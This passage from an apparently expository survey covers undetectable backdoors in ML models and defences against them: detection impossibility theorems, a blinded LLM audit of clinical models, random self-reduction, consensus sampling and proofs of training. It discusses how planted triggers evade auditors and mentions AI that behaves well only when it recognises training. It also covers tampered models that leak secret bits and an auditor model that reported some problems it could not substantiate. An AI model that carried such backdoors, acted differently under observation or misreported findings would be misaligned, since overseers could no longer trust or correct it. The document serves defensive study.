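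To show that such networks can learn something useful, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one to represent small greyscale pictures of clothes. A simple classifier that used these representations was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The network's first layer compressed 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(*m*/*n*) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at that size. They leave the exact distance for particular sizes to future work.

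In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the secret change produced an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. A standard check for bell-curve randomness also found nothing unusual in a tampered layer. But these planted changes affected the output much less than any change likely to exist for an honest layer of that size, so an unlimited search could expose the tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient tests still couldn't, but they haven't proved it.

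Current language models don't meet the three conditions, since their first layers change during training. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Alkis Kalavasis and others extended full-access backdoors to some language models in 2024 using iO. However, even the honest models in that comparison had to contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary developer would include. Two other constructions from 2026 target realistic image classifiers, but the evidence that they are undetectable is either computational or experimental.

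For a pretrained model, outsiders usually lack the reference distribution of honest models that a claim of indistinguishability needs. The developer of a large language model typically trains it once, at great expense, and outsiders rarely know all the data, code and random starting values, so they can't produce a second honest model for comparison. The theorems therefore don't prove that detecting tampering in such a model is impossible. But an auditor who finds an odd feature in the weights may not be able to tell whether it comes from tampering or unusual data.

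A company that adapts openly published weights for a customer can't hide anything in the random starting values, and an auditor can subtract the published weights and examine only what the company changed. None of the full-access theorems described here covers this case.

### Detectors that don't know the attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a different kind of impossibility, which holds without unproved assumptions even if the auditor has unlimited computing time. In their setting, the attacker replaces some of the training examples, and someone else trains the model in a standard way. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker altered the data. It must work against every attack whose examples come from a sufficiently different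 distribution.

If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than guessing against some attack, even if it is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

Suppose each clean example is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, and the attacker draws all the training data from a hidden set of 1,000 of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, so a detector given the hidden set could tell them apart almost perfectly from one example. A detector without the hidden set has to look for repetitions, and it needs 38 examples for an even chance of seeing one. If the attacker picks the hidden set at random, the data look just like clean data until something repeats. So for any detector, there is some hidden set it will fail to detect.

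Except in very small tables, real data have too many possible values for repetitions to help. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector of this kind would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples to reduce its error to 10%. For Iris, a dataset with a few measurements of each flower, the minimum is about ten.

In this theorem, the attack may depend on the detector, so a detector built for a known type of attack can still work, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that many do. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, a single attack defeats all efficient detectors, including those built specifically to catch it. Their result is more discouraging for an auditor who knows what to look for, but it depends on unproved assumptions and, when the auditor has full access to the model, covers only a few types of network.

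Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers evaluate detectors. They found that almost all published defences had been tested only on models with backdoors, so nobody knew how often these defences raised false alarms on clean models.

### What a blinded audit found

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, included clean models in their test. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value of a measurement such as blood pressure. The auditor, OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra, could only query the models and didn't know which were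 flawed. It audited each one three times.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence comes from 24 models, and the auditor found the flaw in 23 of them. A program that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found the flaw in all 24, but they designed it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors.

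False alarms were a bigger problem. The language model reported an average of 17 problems per audit for clean models and 10 for flawed ones. Liu and Yang fixed a test in advance, and 60% of the 1,089 reports they could check failed it. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something they couldn't find in the audited model.

Their counts show how well the audits would work as a distinguisher. The language model listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, so calling a model tampered whenever the list isn't empty gives an advantage of at most 3/24, or 0.125. A better rule is to check only the first problem on the list against the model, and call the model tampered if that problem passes the check. The first problem was the planted flaw in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models, and it passed the check in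 only 6 of the 24 audits of clean models, so this rule has an advantage of about 0.94 − 0.25 = 0.69.

The flaws in this experiment were the kind that queries can find. The underestimated subgroups made up 6% to 13% of patients, so even 100 randomly chosen patients would almost certainly include some of them. The planted error was also large enough to turn a predicted risk of 40% into about 20%. The language model missed only one flaw, which affected 18% of patients but was the smallest of the reversed effects. The instructions also named the three types of problem to report, so the study doesn't show how well the auditor would do with an unexpected type. The study used only one language model and one dataset.

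An undetectable backdoor differs from a common fault because ordinary inputs almost never trigger it, though its effect can be as large as its owner likes. An auditor's success at finding common faults is therefore weak evidence that the auditor would find a backdoor. That success still makes audits worthwhile for catching crude tampering and mistakes that nobody tried to hide.

Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models usually have query access too, sometimes with the developer's safety filters switched off, and seldom receive the weights or complete training records. The query-access theorem therefore covers their situation, whatever the training procedure. Its proof was written for classifiers and numerical predictors, but the reduction to forging a signature also works for a model that writes text, as long as its input is long enough to contain a signature. With the weights, evaluators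 could notice a signature check that the developer hadn't hidden. To deal with tampering in a model's random numbers, they would need evidence of how the developer generated those numbers.

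## Can harm from an undetectable fault still be prevented?

A company that can't tell whether its model contains a backdoor may still be able to use the model safely. Mitigation means making the outputs correct or harmless without first deciding whether the model is faulty. In 2022, Or Zamir helped construct undetectable backdoors. He has compared mitigation to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

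### Replacing one question with two random ones

A linear function over bits outputs the XOR of a fixed selection of its input bits. Every such function satisfies

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *f*(*r*)

for all inputs *x* and *r*. Suppose a model computes *f* correctly on 99% of inputs, and we need *f*(*x*) for an input *x* that an attacker may have chosen. We draw *r* at random, ask the model about *x* ⊕ *r* and about *r*, and XOR the two answers. Each of the two questions is a uniformly random input when taken by itself, so the model gets each one wrong with probability 1%. Both answers are right with probability at least 98%. With three independent attempts and a majority vote, the error falls to at most 0.12%, and with eleven attempts it is below 3 in 100 million.

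For example, let *f* be the XOR of the first and third bits, so that *f*(1011) = 0, and suppose a tampered model answers 1 on that input. If *r* = 0110, we ask about 1101 and 0110. The correct answer to both is 1, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The planted error has no effect here because we show the model 1011 only if *r* is 0000 or 1011.

This technique, called random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. It would also defeat a backdoor that responds to digital signatures, since a random input almost never contains a valid signature. It works against any backdoor as long as the model is right about most inputs, which the company can check by testing the model on random inputs.

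The company wouldn't need the model if it had exact labelled examples, but with noisy ones, learning the function is the learning parity with noise problem. A suspect model that is nearly always right can then be useful, because no efficient algorithm is known to learn the function from the noisy data.

### Which true labels have enough structure

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general definition. The defender chooses a reference distribution of clean models. Given any suspect model that is accurate on average, the mitigator must produce output distributed almost as if it came from the reference distribution. Average accuracy is the only assumption about the suspect model. The other assumptions concern the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control. Mitigation must also use fewer resources than training a new model,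 because otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

Their strongest result produces an entire clean model. It applies to functions that are weighted sums of XORs of the input bits, where each XOR outputs 1 or −1 and each weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Suppose τ = 0.3. If the suspect model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)² = 0.0025, none of its weights can differ from the true ones by more than 0.1. Every XOR with a nonzero true weight therefore has a weight of at least 0.2 in absolute value in the suspect model, and every other XOR has at most 0.1. A known algorithm finds the XORs with large weights by querying the model, and the attacker can't change which ones it finds. The defender then re-estimates their weights from trustworthy examples.

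This class includes shallow decision trees, but the accuracy requirement is strict. For trees of depth 10 with 1,024 input bits, the theorem allows at most about one error in 38 million inputs. But the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the standard method of learning such trees from random examples takes on the order of 1,024¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps.

For linear functions of real numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues correct one answer at a time. They assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. The method for bits fails here because *x* − *r* may lie outside the region, where the model's accuracy is unknown. They instead choose two points on a line through *x*, each uniformly random by itself, and extrapolate from the model's answers at those points to get the value at *x*.

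Extending the line magnifies errors. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, nearly all the volume is close to the surface, so the two points might lie 0.98 and 0.99 from the centre. The value at the centre is then 99 times the answer at the first point minus 98 times the answer at the second, so an error of 0.001 in each answer can grow to almost 0.2. In general, errors grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the attacker can choose where the corrected answer falls within that margin. A refined version that uses some fresh examples removes any systematic bias, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless.

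The same method works for polynomials of degree *d*, using *d* + 1 points on a line, but errors grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)^*d* in *n* dimensions. For *n* = 100 and *d* = 3, this factor is about 700 million, ignoring constant factors.

Mitigation requires some structure in the labels. Suppose the true label of every input is an independent coin flip. Knowing any number of labels then doesn't help predict the next one, so a query to the model is no more useful than a random labelled example. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a mitigator using *k* examples and *q* queries would be no better than a learner using about 2(*k* + *q*) examples. For practical tasks such as approving loans, nobody knows a rule that derives the right decision on one application from the right decisions on a few random ones.

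Randomised smoothing, which is more widely applicable, runs the model on many inputs close to *x* and combines the outputs. It helps against adversarial examples, but a malicious trainer can corrupt the outputs for all inputs near *x* without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

### Judging one input at run time

A defender could also wait until someone submits an input and then decide whether to trust the model's answer to it. Christiano and colleagues analyse this as a game about a class of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

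1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function *f** from the class that differs from *f* at *x** but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with *x**, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

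The defender sees the function's full description. The attacker must choose *f* before learning the trigger *x**, because otherwise defence can be impossible even for trivial classes. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew *x** could choose an *f* that outputs 1 on *x** and an *f** that outputs 1 on another random input. Whether given *f* or *f**, the defender would see a random function from the class and an unrelated random input.

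With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. The lowest failure probability the defender can guarantee is proportional to *d*ε, up to a maximum of ½. If *d* = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that probability is on the order of 10⁻³, though the constants in the proof sketch give a weaker upper bound of about 1.5%. With the same *d* and ε = 10⁻³, the defender might do no better than guessing.

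The defender wins by relearning the function. With these numbers, it uses the function it received to label about 200,000 random inputs. The chance that *f* and *f** differ on at least one of them is at most 20%. The defender then predicts the submitted input's label from these examples alone, repeats this with new examples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's output, the defender rejects the input.

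An efficient learner can make these predictions in polynomial time, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that, when inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect a decision tree by rejecting any input that leads to a very deep leaf.

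Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reaches depth *a* in the honest tree and depth *b* in the tampered one, the two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. They can disagree on at most a fraction ε, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, *a* is almost always below 20, and *b* is then above 20. Rejecting every input that reaches depth 20 or more therefore causes false alarms at most 0.1% of the time and misses at most 0.1% of triggers. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas no efficient method is known for learning such trees from random examples.

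If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for general circuits. The proof uses the punctured and obfuscated programs described earlier, which differ at a single input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win against them, because ε is only 2⁻ⁿ for *n*-bit inputs. An efficient defender with the original key would too, which suggests that records of how a model was made could help a lot.

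Whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers remains open. Thomas Read found a tampered formula that defeats the obvious defence of looking for gates that receive unusual inputs. The formula differs from the honest one on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to behave well only when it recognises signs of being in training. In that case, the trigger is not random. They also consider relearning an unsatisfying defence there, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how the model arrived at its answer, like the one for decision trees.

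### When correct answers are possible but warnings are not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two ways of handling a malicious input. A detector must flag the input if the model would get it wrong, while a mitigator may either flag it or answer correctly. Neither is allowed to flag many ordinary inputs. They assume the trainer is honest and the attacker only submits inputs, so their results don't directly cover backdoors.

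For classification, a fault can provably be detected exactly when it can be mitigated. A detector can run the mitigator and raise an alarm if the mitigator's answer differs from the model's. Random self-reduction allows the same comparison, since the model is very probably wrong about *x* if the majority vote contradicts its direct answer to *x*. This doesn't contradict the theorems on undetectable backdoors, because the attacker has supplied an input that the auditor couldn't have found.

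The comparison fails for generative models, because two correct answers to the same prompt usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input of level *k* is itself an input of level at least *k* + √*k*, rounded down. A model trained on *K* examples can answer inputs up to roughly level *K*. An attacker can start with an easy input and keep feeding the model's answers back to it until the model fails, which takes around 200 rounds for *K* = 10,000. The attacker then encrypts the resulting input. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so no efficient detector can recognise the hard one.

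However, the attacker can't extract an input much above level *K* + √*K* from the model. The defender therefore leaves the model's training unchanged. When an input arrives, the defender draws a number of new examples proportional to √*K* and uses them to answer slightly harder inputs than the published model can. This works if the attacker has far fewer than *K* examples of its own.

The theorem needs three strong cryptographic tools. The first is a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data and some controlled decryption. The second is a system of short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing except that a statement is true. The third is a signature scheme in which nobody without the key can produce even a second signature on a message that is already signed. The task is artificial, but it shows that a system can fail to detect malicious prompts and still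 answer them well. Researchers have also shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that an external filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt.

### Taking the random choices away from the trainer

Several of the backdoors that stay undetectable even with full access to the weights depend on random numbers that the trainer chose dishonestly. A customer could prevent this by not letting the trainer choose them. The trainer would first publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the training data and program without revealing them. A public source that nobody can steer, such as a lottery draw, would then supply the random numbers. A cryptographic proof of the kind suggested for unlearning would show that the committed program and data, run with those random numbers, produced the delivered weights.

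Public random numbers would block even the backdoor that unlimited computation can't reliably detect, because the trainer could no longer choose the first layer's weights and the secret together. The trainer would have to fix the dataset and settings before seeing the random numbers. Otherwise, the trainer could try many datasets or settings and keep the most useful result.

A billion 16-bit starting weights need about two gigabytes of random numbers, so in practice the public source would supply a short seed and a program would expand it. Because the seed is public, the customer would also have to assume that expanding it doesn't create a pattern the trainer can exploit.

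The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the program. If the overhead were a factor of 1,000, proving a one-day training run would take almost three years on the same hardware. An auditor could repeat the run instead, but that doubles the computation, and the hardware would have to round numbers identically to avoid the forging problem described for unlearning. Repeating only a random 1% of the steps takes less computation, but it would have only a 1% chance of catching a trainer who altered a single step.

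Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the data were free of poisoning, because a trainer could commit to poisoned examples and then follow the agreed program exactly. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a similar gap in proofs that an owner evaluated a model correctly, since the owner can still influence the result by choosing the data, metrics and settings.

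### Proving how a model behaves on average

The protocols that Couteau and colleagues published in September 2026 check claims about the model's behaviour itself. An owner might claim that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts from a certain distribution. Checking this to within a margin *g* normally takes on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, or 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point. If the owner helps, the auditor needs only about 1/*g* evaluations, without having to trust the owner.

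In the simplest version, the auditor picks 10,000 prompts and the owner reports whether the model's answer to each was harmful. The auditor checks that the average of these reports matches the owner's claim, then re-evaluates a few of the answers. To shift the average by one percentage point, the owner has to lie about at least 100 prompts. If the auditor re-evaluates 300 at random, it has a 95% chance of finding a lie. This argument needs no cryptographic assumption. Couteau and colleagues prove that any protocol for detecting a shift of *g* requires the auditor to make on the order of 1/*g* evaluations or more.

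If the prompts must come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/*g*² of them, though it evaluates only a few. With a public generator of synthetic prompts, it needs only about 1/*g* prompts as well. The owner and the auditor may judge some answers differently, for example when people rate them. A version of the protocol tolerates this as long as the average disagreement is less than half the margin.

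The owner must freeze the model before the auditor chooses the prompts, and the result applies only to the distribution tested. If the total variation distance between synthetic and real prompts is 0.01, applying an overall rate measured on synthetic prompts to real ones adds at most one percentage point of error. But for a group that makes up 5% of the synthetic prompts, the bound on the error in the group's rate is 2 × 0.01/(0.05 − 0.01), or 50 percentage points.

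A rare fault barely changes an average. To detect a failure rate of one in a billion, the auditor would need on the order of a billion evaluations, even with the owner's help. A model with a signature backdoor has almost the same average as the honest model, so a certificate can be correct about both. The protocols can certify how often small random changes to an input alter the model's answer, but Couteau and colleagues note that this doesn't certify robustness against every permitted change.

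Where random self-reduction applies, though, a guarantee of average accuracy is enough. If the model is provably right on 99% of uniformly random inputs, the majority vote gives reliable answers on every input, including those an attacker chose.

### Asking several models

Companies that can't establish whether any particular model is safe may still believe that most of a group of independently developed models are. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use this assumption to combine *k* models, of which at least *s* are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm repeats the following steps up to R times:

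1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an answer *y*.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models gives to *y*.
3. Output *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.

If it hasn't output anything after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe and the third writes a program with a hidden security flaw. The third model gives this program probability 10⁻³, while the safe models each give it 10⁻⁹. When the program comes up, the algorithm outputs it with probability equal to the average of the two smallest values divided by the average of all three. This is 10⁻⁹ divided by about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3 in a million. If all three models give an answer the same probability, the algorithm always outputs it when it comes up. Nobody has to recognise the flaw, because the third model's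 unusually high probability is enough for the algorithm to reject the program almost every time.

In any round, the probability of outputting *y* is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, because the average of all *k* cancels. This can't exceed the average probability that the *s* safest models give *y*. Adding up this bound over all unsafe answers and R rounds limits the total risk to R times the average risk of those *s* models. If they produce a flawed program once in a billion answers and R = 20, the combination does so at most once in 50 million, whatever the other models do.

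The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. If it has probability Z of outputting something in a single round, it abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. If the two safe models are identical and the third never gives an answer that they could give, Z is ½, and the algorithm abstains 0.1% of the time after ten rounds. If Z is 0.01, it abstains 90% of the time after ten rounds. Reducing that to 1% takes about 460 rounds, which also raises the bound on the algorithm's risk to 460 times the risk of the safe models.

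Models tend to overlap less on longer answers. Suppose two models differ on each token only as much as a fair coin differs from one that lands heads 51% of the time. They overlap by 99% on one token but by only about 32% on 10,000. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and they mostly leave ways of increasing the overlap to future work.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which is meant to avoid abstention by tracking acceptance probabilities and excluding models it identifies as unsafe. However, no method that always answers can give Kalai and colleagues' guarantee in every case. If three models have no answers in common, any answer comes from just one of them, which may be the unsafe one. A method that always answers therefore needs a further assumption or a weaker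 guarantee.

Consensus sampling also prevents a tampered model from hiding more than log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information in an answer. With R = 15 the limit is four bits per answer, but 32 answers could still be enough to leak a 128-bit key. The algorithm needs the models' true probabilities. A dishonest provider could let its model write a harmful answer and report a low probability for it, making the answer appear to have the other models' support. Whoever runs the algorithm must therefore compute the probabilities from the weights or check them some other way.

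An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* of the models to get a backdoor past the algorithm. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, are a more serious problem because the same one often works on many models. If all the models give unsafe answers to a prompt, the combination does too.
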